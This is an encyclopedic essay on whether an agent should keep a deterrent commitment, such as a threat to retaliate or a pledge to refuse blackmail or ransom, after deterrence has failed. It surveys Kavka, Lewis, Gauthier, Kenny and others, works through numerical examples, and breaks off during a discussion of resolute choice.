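# Whether to keep a commitment after the threat it was meant to prevent

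## The choice that remains after deterrence has failed

Deterrence means preventing a harmful act by giving the person who might commit it reason to expect that the act won't be worthwhile. A state deters invasion by committing to strike back, and a government deters kidnappers by committing never to pay a ransom. When these commitments work, nobody has to carry them out. But sometimes the invasion or kidnapping happens anyway. Whoever made the commitment must then decide whether to keep it, even though keeping it will leave them worse off than breaking it and can no longer prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. Philosophers, decision theorists and game theorists disagree about what a rational agent would do at that point, and about whether a rational agent could have made the commitment in the first place.

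### A defender and a target

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a nuclear superpower, N, that regards the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against a nuclear attack by its rival. N is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to carry it out, but fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. N also recognises that if its rival obliterated it in a surprise attack, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps release enough fallout to destroy the human race. N would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

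N needs a deterrent intention, which is a conditional intention to retaliate that an agent forms to prevent the occasion for retaliating. Kavka called such intentions "self-stultifying" because, when they succeed, they prevent the circumstances in which the agent would act on them. N can strongly want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out at all. If the rival attacks anyway, N still has the intention but has lost its reason for wanting it.

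The target of a threat can also face this choice, as when a government has pledged not to negotiate with hostage-takers. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes this pledge as central to United States antiterrorism policy and says that Israel and other countries have shared it. The reasoning is that kidnappers who expect to gain nothing will stop kidnapping. Yet kidnappings continued, and governments that had made the pledge gave way. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen in 1985 and 1986, and in 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) models the problem as a game in which, as Sandler and Arce summarise it, the government makes its pledge before it knows how harmful a refusal will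 be. If a sufficiently important person is captured, refusing can be worse for the government than conceding. Economists call such a policy time inconsistent, meaning that the agent has reason to announce it in advance but also to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version of this choice without the politics. An artificial agent trades on the stock market, and a researcher can predict its behaviour perfectly from its source code. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is deployed, only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. The researcher is very averse to risk and will deploy the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that would refuse to pay is therefore never threatened,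 but once the virus has been deployed, the agent loses less by paying.

### Terms

A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent will do in each situation it may face. A commitment is whatever ties the agent to that policy, whether an intention, a disposition, a reputation or a device that removes the other options. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described this sort of commitment as a surrender of choice that leaves the agent worse off than necessary if the tactic fails.

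A threat is a declared intention to harm someone if they do not comply, when carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. In Schelling's account, someone who threatens says he will do something that he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. Schelling suggested the word "warning" for a statement that merely points out what the speaker would have every incentive to do. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser may reasonably wonder whether he means it. A policy of refusing blackmail need not threaten anybody, but it is difficult for the same reason threats are, because it requires the agent, once blackmailed, to do something the agent would then rather not do.

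A policy can be assessed ex ante, before anyone knows whether a threat or attack will come, or ex post, afterwards. Two standards of justification correspond to these points of view. Act-level justification depends on what the agent can expect an act to bring about from the moment of acting. MacIntosh (2022) calls the theory of rationality built on this standard the received theory, which counts an action as rational only if the action itself advances the agent's aims. Policy-level justification depends on whether the act belongs to a policy that was, or is, best to have.

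"Right" and "wrong" can also refer either to whether an act serves the agent's ends or to whether it is moral. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) separated a paradox about rationality from one about morality. In the first, forming an intention may serve one's ends even though fulfilling it would not. In the second, forming an intention may be good even though fulfilling it would be evil. Lewis thought the two paradoxes merge when the ends are morally good and so urgent that failing to pursue them efficiently would itself be wrong. The blackmail example that follows concerns rationality alone.

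### A worked example

Suppose an agent receives at most one blackmail threat a year. It loses 10 if it yields and 100 if it refuses, because blackmailers in this example always carry out a refused threat. They choose their targets by reputation, threatening a known yielder with probability 0.5 in any year and a known refuser with probability 0.02.

| Known policy | Chance of a threat in a year | Cost if a threat comes | Expected cost a year |
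|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |

Before any threat is made, refusing is the better policy because its expected loss is 3 a year lower than that of yielding. Over fifty years, a refuser can expect one threat and a total loss of 100, while a yielder can expect twenty-five threats and a total loss of 250.

The general condition takes two lines. Let *p* be the price of yielding and *h* the harm that follows a refusal, and let *y* and *r* be the yearly chances that a known yielder and a known refuser receive a threat. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

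*r* × *h* < *y* × *p*, which is the same as *r* / *y* < *p* / *h*.

Refusing is the better policy if the refuser's chance of a threat, divided by the yielder's, is less than the price divided by the harm. Here the first ratio is 0.04 and the second is 0.1, so refusing is better. It would no longer be better if the refuser's chance of a threat rose above 0.05 or the harm rose above 250. A reputation that cuts threats to a twenty-fifth of their former number is worth having as long as the harm is less than twenty-five times the price. If a reputation has no effect on the number of threats, it is worth nothing, and a refuser loses more than a yielder whenever the harm exceeds the price.

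In Soares and Fallenstein's story, the prediction is perfect and *r* is zero, so refusal is the better policy however large the harm. Real refusers do receive threats. One reason is that a blackmailer may misjudge the target. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) considers a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting payment. Another is that some threateners do not much mind a refusal. Sandler and Arce observe that a fanatical group may take hostages even when it believes the government will concede nothing, since a failed mission can still advertise the cause or produce a martyr. Against such groups *r* stays close to *y*, and there is little reason to adopt a refusal policy even ex ante.

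The same formula applies to the defender. Suppose an attack does damage of 10, and the defender loses a further 90 by retaliating, without undoing any of the damage. As in the table, a defender who absorbs the attack loses 10 and one who retaliates loses 100. If a known retaliator has a 0.02 probability of being attacked each year and a known non-retaliator has a 0.5 probability, retaliation is the better policy by the same margin.

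Once the threat arrives, the refuser loses 100 if it refuses and 10 if it pays, whatever the yearly averages are. The act-level standard therefore favours paying. The policy-level standard favours refusing, because the policy of refusing has an expected loss of 2 a year and the policy of paying has an expected loss of 5. Both calculations are correct. The threat's arrival does not prove that the agent misjudged the odds, since the example assumes that the yearly chance of 0.02 is correct, and an event with that chance sometimes happens.

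The figure of 0.02, however, applies only to an agent whom others expect to refuse. A blackmailer can do the act-level sum as easily as the target can. If he believes the target will be guided by it, he expects to be paid, and the target loses the protection that made refusal attractive. *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence* (Lee 1985) presents the corresponding problem for nuclear weapons as a contradiction. It is rational to threaten retaliation even though carrying it out would not be rational, but an opponent who can see that the threatener would have no reason to follow through will not believe the threat, so it is not rational to make it either. An agent that fully accepts the act-level standard may therefore be unable to benefit from the policy unless it can hide that it accepts the standard or change its own incentives.

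### Cases that raise no puzzle

Many actual commitments avoid this conflict, and Lewis listed ways they can do so. In some of them the agent doesn't need a genuine intention. It may be able to deter by pretending. In the worked example, a yielder who could pass for a refuser would be threatened only as often as a refuser, and would lose only what a yielder loses by giving in each time. Its expected loss would be 0.2 a year, far less than under either honest policy. The agent might instead make its response automatic, so that it has nothing left to decide when the attack comes. It might rely on the other side's fear of uncontrolled rage, or leave everyone uncertain about what it would do. A deterrent intention may also be a bad idea from the start, because it is too risky, unlikely to succeed or damaging to relations.

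In other cases the agent has a good reason to follow through when the time comes. Retaliation may achieve something, or have some chance of doing so. It may also protect a reputation, which the agent may have staked deliberately to make its threat believable. Suppose a single payment would cause an agent known for refusing to become known for yielding from the following year. The payment saves 90 now but adds 3 to the expected cost of each later year, so after thirty years (ignoring any discount for delay) the added costs cancel the saving. An agent with more than thirty later years ahead of it should refuse even by the act-level standard, so its policy and its interests no longer conflict.

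These exceptions cover many cases. Kavka conceded that bluffing will usually be promising and that few actual situations will meet his conditions, although he noted that writers on strategy often claim that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate. Lewis went further and called the paradoxical account of American nuclear deterrence "completely bogus". He argued that no commander could know after a nuclear attack that nothing remained to be gained, because a counterattack might destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired or help to stop the war. Hostage policy is rarely a pure case either, because a government that pays one group this month will have to deal with others later. The pure case is still worth studying because reputation and future benefit often provide only part of the reason for holding firm, and someone who faces a loss of 100 with ten years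 ahead of him needs to know whether the policy itself gives him any of the rest.

The puzzle arises in the worked example only if blackmailers can tell a real refuser from a pretender, the agent is still free to pay, its response this time has no effect on later threats, and refusing does no other good.

### Five answers

Kavka and Lewis accept both calculations. They hold that making a commitment and following through on it are different acts, and that the first can be right while the second is wrong. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form the intention to follow through, because having it benefits the agent, then it is also rational to act on it. MacIntosh (1991) examines this argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew part of it and proposed that a commitment gives the agent reason to act only while the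 agent can still expect to do better under the whole policy than if it had made no commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should choose as if the threat had not yet been made, and so should refuse blackmail even after the letter has arrived. The remaining view, which draws on Schelling and on the game theory of Lapan and Sandler, is that a commitment has force only if a reputation or a binding device gives the agent a reason to keep it or leaves it no alternative.

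## The view that committing can be right and following through wrong

Kavka and Lewis hold that a defender may be right to commit itself to retaliation even though it would be wrong to retaliate. They therefore advise a defender whose threat has failed not to carry it out. The difficulties arise earlier, when the defender has to acquire an intention that it already knows it should never act on.

### Kavka's three paradoxes

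Kavka called the predicament of his superpower N a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. It probably has to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. That intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do about as much as the offence or less.
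4. If the offence took place anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

Kavka assumed that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, an agent should perform the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the best balance of good over bad results, each weighted by its probability. He applied this only where failing to act would probably expose people to serious injustice, and where acting carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He thought that with these limits, even many people who regard some acts as wrong whatever the consequences could accept the assumption.

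This view conflicts with what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle is hard to give up. If a man's murder plan fails only because his victim has a heart attack first, he seems just as bad as a murderer. The principle also seems to hold for conditional intentions. Someone who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is nearly as bad as a killer, even if the neighbour keeps quiet.

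In a Special Deterrent Situation, however, forming the intention to retaliate will very likely prevent a catastrophe and carries only a small risk that the agent will do something terrible. Kavka's premise implies that the agent should form it. His first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong.

Kavka argues that the Wrongful Intentions Principle makes the morality of an intention depend solely on the act intended. That is usually reasonable, because most intentions affect the world only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also changes the rival's conduct whether or not the agent ever acts on it. Kavka called such effects autonomous. Because of them, an agent can want to have the intention without wanting to do evil, although it accepts some risk that it will apply the sanction.

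The second paradox, Kavka argued, is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate. Such an agent knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. An agent that does not treat these reasons as conclusive for itself is not morally good, and one that does but is still disposed to retaliate is not rational. The agent could make itself pledge to retaliate, but in Kavka's view that would only be an attempt to form the intention. A rational intention has to arise in the right way from the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and here the agent thinks the reasons are against it.

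Kavka accepted that the disposition is rational in the sense that having it serves the agent's aims, but thought it irrational in an equally important sense. A deliberately formed intention is the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the intended act. The reasons for these two acts usually agree, but in a Special Deterrent Situation they do not. A vengeful person, who wants to punish offenders regardless of the harm to others, could easily form the intention. The result contradicts the common belief that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

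The third paradox is that a good agent may be morally required to try to corrupt itself. Writers on strategy had already noted that a defender whose threats nobody believes can hand control of the sanction to an automatic device or to someone eager to punish. Kavka added that this person could be the defender's own future self. The agent cannot simply decide to have the intention to punish, so it must start a process, such as re-education, that it expects to change its values. Kavka compared the agent to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

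Kavka argued that bluffing is not a better plan than trying to become wicked, because the agent could do both and fall back on the bluff if the attempt failed. With enough at stake, even a small chance of success would add a great deal of expected utility. He also considered an agent that already has the corrupt intention, as nuclear powers perhaps do. The same reasoning implies that it would be wrong for that agent to reform.

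The philosopher Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because a justified sacrifice would preserve integrity. Kavka answered that an agent can lose virtue without doing wrong, by rightly starting a process that later makes the agent less virtuous. He still found this conclusion hard to accept. He thought people would most admire an agent who sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails, over one who succeeds or one who refuses. He did not claim to have an entirely satisfactory solution.

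### Two acts, judged separately

Lewis was less troubled by the conflict. Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy must also accept the acts it requires. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis answered that forming an intention and later retaliating are separate acts, so someone can approve of one and condemn the other without contradiction. He acknowledged that forming the intention, though right, might cause the wrongful retaliation. In the worked example, the defender has a reason to commit, because committing lowers the expected loss each year, and a reason not to follow through, because retaliating after an attack adds to the loss.

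In a footnote, Lewis considered an argument for Gauthier's side. An intention seems to be some compound of belief and desire about one's own future acts, so an agent cannot acquire one merely by muttering "I shall". To intend to retaliate, the agent would have to implant something in itself that would motivate retaliation, and that would be a desire. Retaliating would then satisfy the desire and so would apparently be rational. Lewis replied that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy one desire that did not cohere with the others and would not serve the agent's desires as a whole. N might, for instance, have given itself a desire for revenge while still caring far more about the survival of the human race.

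This reply works only if the implanted desire remains at odds with the agent's other desires. If revenge came to matter more to the agent than anything else, retaliating would serve its desires as a whole. The moral objection would remain, but Lewis could no longer call the act instrumentally irrational on these grounds. He referred readers to Kavka's toxin puzzle for the difficulty of implanting such an intention. In that puzzle, someone would profit from intending to do something that he will have no reason to do.

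In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit defended Lewis with an example that makes the two verdicts easier to accept together. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Giving in might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his risk of arrest. But the man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. Under the drug, he will not respond to threats and will be unable to call the police, so the robber will have less reason to kill anyone. Taking the drug is rational, even though it makes the man act irrationally while it lasts, such as by beating his children because he loves them and burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

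Parfit called this Schelling's Case. Gauthier objected that the man's crazy acts are rational on any view, because they benefit him by convincing the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Nothing the man does afterwards is needed to convince the robber, so the beatings and the burning have only bad effects. Parfit found it very hard to believe that these acts could be rational simply because they result from a state that was useful to be in.

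He used the same example to explain where Gauthier's objection to Lewis goes wrong. The man's plan requires him to be in the drugged state, but the harm he does in that state is an unwelcome side effect that the plan does not require. One can say that the harmful acts "should" happen, meaning that he should arrange things so that they will, without thinking that he acts rationally in performing them. In a separate argument against Gauthier, Parfit described a castaway who has usefully become disposed to ignore threats and then receives one that would be fatal to ignore.

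Schelling's Case strongly supports the claim that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. It is less useful for Kavka's second paradox, because the drugged man has lost his ability to deliberate, whereas N is supposed to foresee and intend the retaliation with a clear head. The drug is closer to the self-alteration in Kavka's third paradox, or to a device that removes the choice.

### One person and two verdicts

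Judging the acts separately leaves open how to judge the person who performs them. Lewis imagined American missile crews who really did intend to retaliate, even when retaliation would serve no purpose except vengeance. They would be benefactors, because by forming that intention they would have protected their country in the best way possible. They would also be fiends, because they would be ready to massacre millions of people, most of them powerless subjects of the government that had attacked.

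Lewis answered that such a person is a strange mixture of good and evil, and that no further verdict is needed. Only a last judgment, which had to send the whole person to heaven or hell, would need to combine the two. The person might have started out good and then corrupted himself, but Lewis thought it more likely that he would merely have neglected to improve himself, so that good and evil were present all along. Lewis did not condemn vengefulness as such, because he thought it inseparable from loyalty to one's country, but he could not excuse vengeance that fell almost entirely on the wrong people.

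Lewis compared the missile crews to someone who sells his soul to the Devil to save seven others, and who seems to become both a hero and a damned soul. A Christian, he said, should reply that the Devil has no power to make such a bargain. Lewis likewise denied that real nuclear deterrence involved rightly forming an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. He argued that no commander could know that a counterattack would be useless. He also believed that American forces intended to launch one only if, and only to the extent that, it would be right. He thought this intention was enough to deter, because even a strike aimed solely at unfired missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy could not be sure that the Americans would stop there. If they did intend something worse, in his view, they had been wrong to form that intention, because it added danger without adding any protection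 they needed.

Kavka and Kenny had suggested that one paradoxical threat must remain in the background, the threat to answer an all-out attack on cities with another. Lewis replied that American plans for massive attacks did not prove an intention to use them, and that nobody could tell an attack was all-out while it was happening. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, disagreed with Lewis and thought that real states had maintained the policy of massive retaliation, though perhaps inconsistently or only as a last resort. If Lewis was right about the facts, nuclear deterrence is a poor example of the paradox, but an agent could still face it elsewhere.

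### Whether the intention itself is wrong

In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny (1985) agreed that retaliation would be wrong, pointing out that a strike cannot make a failed deterrent effective retrospectively. But he concluded that intending to retaliate is wrong too. He argued that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend it, and that adding a condition helps only when the act would be legitimate in that condition. One may intend to imprison a person if a court convicts him, because imprisoning a convicted person can be legitimate. Massacring civilians is never legitimate, so it is always wrong to intend it, even conditionally.

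Kenny considered a defence very like Kavka's, which the journalist Clifford Longley had attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes. Suppose someone has a duty to prevent a situation, and can be sure of preventing it only by intending to act immorally if it arises. According to this defence, the intention is then not clearly immoral. Kenny found Bishop B. C. Butler's reply decisive. Butler had argued that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise, and that nobody can in fact be certain that deterrence will always succeed.

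This reply works against an argument that relies on certainty, but Kavka's argument does not rely on it. He required only that the intention would very likely deter, and he accepted a small risk that the agent would carry it out. He also recognised that people who absolutely forbid intending wrong would reject some or all of his paradoxes. The disagreement is over whether preventing a catastrophe can justify intending mass murder.

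Kenny conceded that deterrence may not need a firm intention to use the weapons. Leaders could deter by keeping the option open, and an enemy might fear the weapons whatever anyone had declared. But he held that being willing to commit murder is as absolutely wrong as intending to, and that deterrence requires this willingness from everyone in the chain of command. He would therefore ask defenders of the policy what they thought they should do if it failed. He called anyone who would use the weapons "a man with murder in his heart", but he could discuss risks and costs with someone who answered that they should surrender.

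Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Kavka and Lewis about rationality but not about morality. He allowed that an agent who carries out a threat that it was rational to make might not be irrational, but he thought the act itself was irrational, since the agent has no independent reason for it. He held that a moral justification for making a threat also justifies carrying it out.

Dworkin's example was an announcement that drunk drivers will have to pay into a fund for the medical expenses of accident victims. The authorities would not be entitled to take money from drivers who had injured nobody without fair warning, but with it they are, because the drivers could have avoided the charge and had no right to drive drunk. A threat to bomb civilians cannot be justified to them in this way, as most of them neither attack anyone nor help those who do. Dworkin concluded that bombing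 them is wrong because threatening them is wrong. Kenny had reasoned in the opposite direction, arguing that the intention is wrong because the act is wrong.

Dworkin also tried to show that intentions matter apart from the risks they create. He imagined two devices that each deflect half of all incoming missiles. The first sends them to the enemy's cities. The second returns them to their launch sites, many of which happen to be near cities, so civilians may be in equal danger. A defender using the first device needs the civilians to stay in danger, and would have to choose new targets if the enemy moved them. A defender using the second would not need to change anything if the enemy moved the launch sites away from cities. Dworkin thought the second device permissible and the first impermissible, although someone who looked only at consequences would see no difference if the risks were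 equal.

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but rejected the argument that it is wrong because it involves a wrongful intention. According to Dworkin, McMahan objected that a bluff would then be equally wrong, since a bluffing leader has to leave subordinates intending to retaliate. Dworkin answered that the subordinates intend only to obey orders, and that two impermissible acts need not be equally bad anyway. Kenny would not have accepted the point about orders, because he objected precisely to the willingness to massacre when ordered.

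### Whether a rational agent can have the intention

Kroon accepted that it can be rational to form a deterrent intention and irrational to act on it. He rejected Kavka's further claim that a rational and good agent cannot form such an intention. If Kroon is right, N can have the intention without first corrupting itself.

Kroon rejected the objection that someone who intends to retaliate is disposed to act irrationally and so cannot be fully rational. Kroon argued that a thing's dispositions do not depend on what it would do in every conceivable circumstance. A glass is fragile even if it would not shatter under some extraordinary conditions, and a healthy person is not irrational now merely because Alzheimer's disease would make her so. An agent that forms a deterrent intention is doing all it can to avoid the circumstances in which it would act irrationally.

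The cases differ because nobody plans to get Alzheimer's disease and then act irrationally. Kroon therefore described a woman, Smith, who would become psychotic if her enemies did a certain thing to her. She knows that they hold back only because they fear what she would then do, and she declines a treatment that might cure her. Her refusal seems rational. But Kroon admitted that Smith does not intend her psychotic behaviour, so her case is more like that of Parfit's drugged man than that of N.

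Kroon then considered an argument close to Kavka's own, that a rational agent can form a conditional intention only after judging that the intended act would be rational if the condition were met. Kroon denied that rational agents must deliberate in this way. A theory of rational choice requires an agent's choices to match what it recommends, but need not prescribe how the agent reaches them. If forming the intention is the rational choice, an agent might form it without first approving of the retaliation.

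Kroon set out another argument that is harder to dismiss, though he rejected its conclusion too. A fully rational agent is entitled to expect that she will choose rationally if an attack comes. She knows that the rational choice will then be not to retaliate, so she is entitled to believe that she wouldn't. It is difficult to see how she could seriously intend to retaliate while believing this. The argument does not depend on how she forms intentions, and an adversary who knows that she is rational can use the same reasoning to predict that she will not retaliate.

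## The view that a rational commitment makes following through rational

Kavka argued that a rational agent cannot intend to retaliate, because it knows that retaliating would be irrational. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued in the opposite direction, that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to do so. He withdrew this conclusion about threats in 1994, but other writers have looked for better arguments for it.

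### Gauthier's 1984 argument

Suppose a defender values peace at 0, an unanswered attack at −60, and an attack it retaliates against at −100. Its enemy will attack with probability 0.5 if the defender does not intend to retaliate, and with probability 0.1 if it sincerely intends to.

| Defender's plan | Chance of attack | Value if attacked | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not retaliate | 0.5 | −60 | −30 |
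| Retaliate | 0.1 | −100 | −10 |

MacIntosh, in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs several versions of Gauthier's argument. The central one has three steps:

1. It is rational to do whatever has the highest expected utility. Forming the intention has an expected value of −10 and not forming it has an expected value of −30, so it is rational to form the intention.
2. A rational agent cannot intend to do something that it thinks would be irrational.
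3. Since a rational agent can and should form the intention, retaliating after an attack must be rational.

Kavka accepted step 2 but reasoned from it in the opposite direction, because retaliating after an attack turns a loss of 60 into a loss of 100. MacIntosh adds that Gauthier's version can look like wishful thinking, since Gauthier seems to infer that retaliation is rational from the fact that the agent would benefit if it were. Gauthier therefore needed a separate reason for judging the act by the intention rather than the intention by the act.

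Gauthier found one in the way agents choose. A straightforward maximizer picks the act with the best expected results every time it chooses. After an attack it would prefer −60 to −100, and an enemy who knows this has no reason to fear its threat. Another kind of agent adopts the disposition with the best expected results and then acts on it. This agent can deter its enemy, so a straightforward maximizer would do better to become one. Gauthier concluded that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt, even if a different act would now have better results. MacIntosh calls this the Inheritance Principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition.

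Gauthier added the condition that nothing has changed since the commitment except what the agent had already allowed for. The defender in the example knew there was a 0.1 chance of an attack, so the attack does not release it from its commitment. The defender would have grounds to reconsider if it discovered that no threat could have influenced this enemy.

The defender would do even better if it could form the intention to retaliate but not retaliate if deterrence failed. That would have an expected value of 0.1 × −60, or −6. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier explains why an agent cannot choose this combination, using the example of a promise to return someone's help. A person can sincerely promise to help and later break the promise, but he cannot plan to do both, because if he has already decided not to help, his promise isn't sincere. For the same reason, the defender has to choose between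 the options with expected values of −30 and −10.

Kroon thinks Gauthier's argument rests on the agent's integrity over time. If the defender formed an intention rationally and nothing about the defender has changed, it seems odd to call the defender irrational for carrying it out. But Kroon argues that this concern for integrity also counts against Gauthier. The defender rejects vicious and useless acts in every other context, so it is hard to see how it could keep its integrity while forming an intention to commit one.

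### Constrained maximization and translucency

Gauthier used the same idea to defend moral constraints in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His main example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by breaking an agreement to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. A straightforward maximizer breaks the agreement. A constrained maximizer keeps it if they expect the other person to do the same, and otherwise breaks it.

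The theory works only if other people can respond to the agent's disposition. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) describes a game in which players first adopt dispositions, then meet and try to read each other, and only then make their separate choices. Without those earlier stages, being a constrained maximizer would not influence anyone and so bring no advantage.

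According to Parfit (2001), Gauthier denied that it would be better to appear trustworthy and then cheat. He argued that people are too translucent for this, since they sometimes cannot conceal what they really intend when they negotiate.

How translucent agents need to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose that cheating a cooperative partner is worth 4, mutual cooperation 3 and mutual defection 1. The partner is a constrained maximizer who reads the agent's disposition correctly with probability *q*, and both players defect whenever the partner expects defection. An agent who is willing to cooperate can then expect 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, and a cheat can expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. The cooperator does better if *q* is above 0.6. If the partner is right 80 per cent of the time, the cooperator can expect 2.6 and the cheat 1.6, but if the partner can only guess (*q* = 0.5), the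 cheat can expect 2.5 and the cooperator 2.

A similar calculation applies to deterrence. Suppose the enemy always recognises a sincere intention and detects a bluff with probability *d*. A bluffing defender then faces an attack with probability 0.1 + 0.4*d*, and since it won't retaliate, its expected value is −6 − 24*d*. This is worse than a sincere defender's −10 once *d* exceeds one sixth. With these numbers, sincerity is the better policy even if the enemy's intelligence service is rather poor.

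Translucency therefore explains why an agent might need a real disposition to retaliate, but not why acting on it would be rational. Lewis could accept all these figures and still say that the defender was right to commit itself and would be wrong to retaliate.

### Whether the disposition outlasts the attack

In *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), Mark Vorobej argued that retaliating is irrational by Gauthier's own principle. He excluded cases in which some outside factor fixes the response before the attack, so the defender is free to choose after it. As MacIntosh reports the objection, Vorobej granted that an act is rational if it expresses the disposition with the best expected results. Before the attack, that is the disposition to retaliate. After the attack, keeping this disposition leads to an outcome valued at −100 and dropping it leads to one valued at −60, so the best disposition is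 now not to retaliate, and retaliating is irrational. If a rational agent cannot intend an irrational act, it cannot form the intention to retaliate even before the attack.

Gauthier replied that the defender took the possibility of an attack into account when it adopted the disposition, so counting the harm of retaliating after the attack would be double counting. MacIntosh disagreed because the disposition might still have prevented an attack when the defender made its original calculation, but after the attack it can only cause further harm.

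Gauthier could insist that only the choice of disposition before the attack matters. MacIntosh thought this restriction arbitrary, since the defender can also choose its disposition between the attack and its response, and that choice is closer to the act. If the principle applies to both choices, it requires the defender to make sure before the attack that it will retaliate, and to make sure after it that it won't. MacIntosh later called this the reversion problem. Gauthier suggested to him in correspondence that an agent who would revert cannot have had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because everyone would know that it wouldn't keep its commitments. MacIntosh agreed, but he thought that an agent whose desires stay the same will always have a reason to revert.

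The objection shows that Gauthier combined two standards. He used the act-level standard to argue that the defender should adopt the disposition, based on the expected effects of adopting it, but used the policy-level standard to judge the retaliation. If the act-level standard is also applied to the disposition after the attack, it will always follow that the defender should drop it. To avoid that result, Gauthier would have to explain why the earlier assessment still has authority after the attack, and the fact that the defender would benefit if it did doesn't explain why it does.

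MacIntosh considered whether the nature of an intention could give the defender a reason to follow through. An intention might be a promise to oneself, but a defender who cares only about minimising harm does not care about keeping promises. It might be a decision to stop deliberating, but after the attack the defender has good reason to start again. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also rejects the appeal to self-promises and Gauthier's argument that an intention can make the intended act rational.

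The intention might instead be a mechanism in the agent's head that the agent cannot switch off. Installing one could be rational, but the defender would not then choose to retaliate when the time came. MacIntosh compares the defender to a man who puts slow poison in someone's soup, then repents and learns that there is no antidote. He killed the victim freely, but he did not choose to kill him after the victim drank the soup. Such a mechanism would deter the enemy, but Gauthier wanted to show that a free agent could rationally choose to retaliate after the attack.

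### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen approached the problem through the theory of plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) explains the theory's three ways of choosing over time. A myopic chooser starts on the plan that looks best without asking whether it will later want to continue. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices, rules out any plan it would abandon, and takes the best of the others. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it would later choose differently without the plan.

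In the deterrence example, a myopic defender would plan to retaliate and then change its mind after an attack. If the enemy could foresee this, the plan would be worth −30. A sophisticated defender would also foresee the change of mind and would not make the plan, so it would expect −30 as well. A resolute defender would expect −10.

Jaffray illustrates the differences with a gamble that involves no opponent. An urn contains thirty red balls and sixty others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the chance of drawing red. Suppose someone with this preference values a prize of 100 on red at 33.3, but values the same prize on black alone, or on yellow alone, at only 25. Before a fair coin lands, he must choose between two options:

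- **Bet now.** He receives 1 for certain. He also wins 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- **Wait for the coin.** After heads he can bet on red, or bet on black and receive 2 for certain. After tails he can bet on red, or bet on yellow and receive 2 for certain.

If he bets now, his chance of winning the 100 is one third whatever the proportions in the urn, so he values the bet at 34.3. The best plan is to wait and then bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails. This plan wins the 100 in the same cases but gives him 2 for certain instead of 1, so he values it at 35.3.

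If the coin lands heads, however, he no longer finds the plan attractive, because betting on black is now worth 27 to him and betting on red is worth 33.3. A myopic chooser waits and then switches to red. A sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and bets straight away, although waiting and sticking to the plan would have given him 1 more whatever colour came up. Only a resolute chooser, who waits and sticks to the plan, gets the extra 1.

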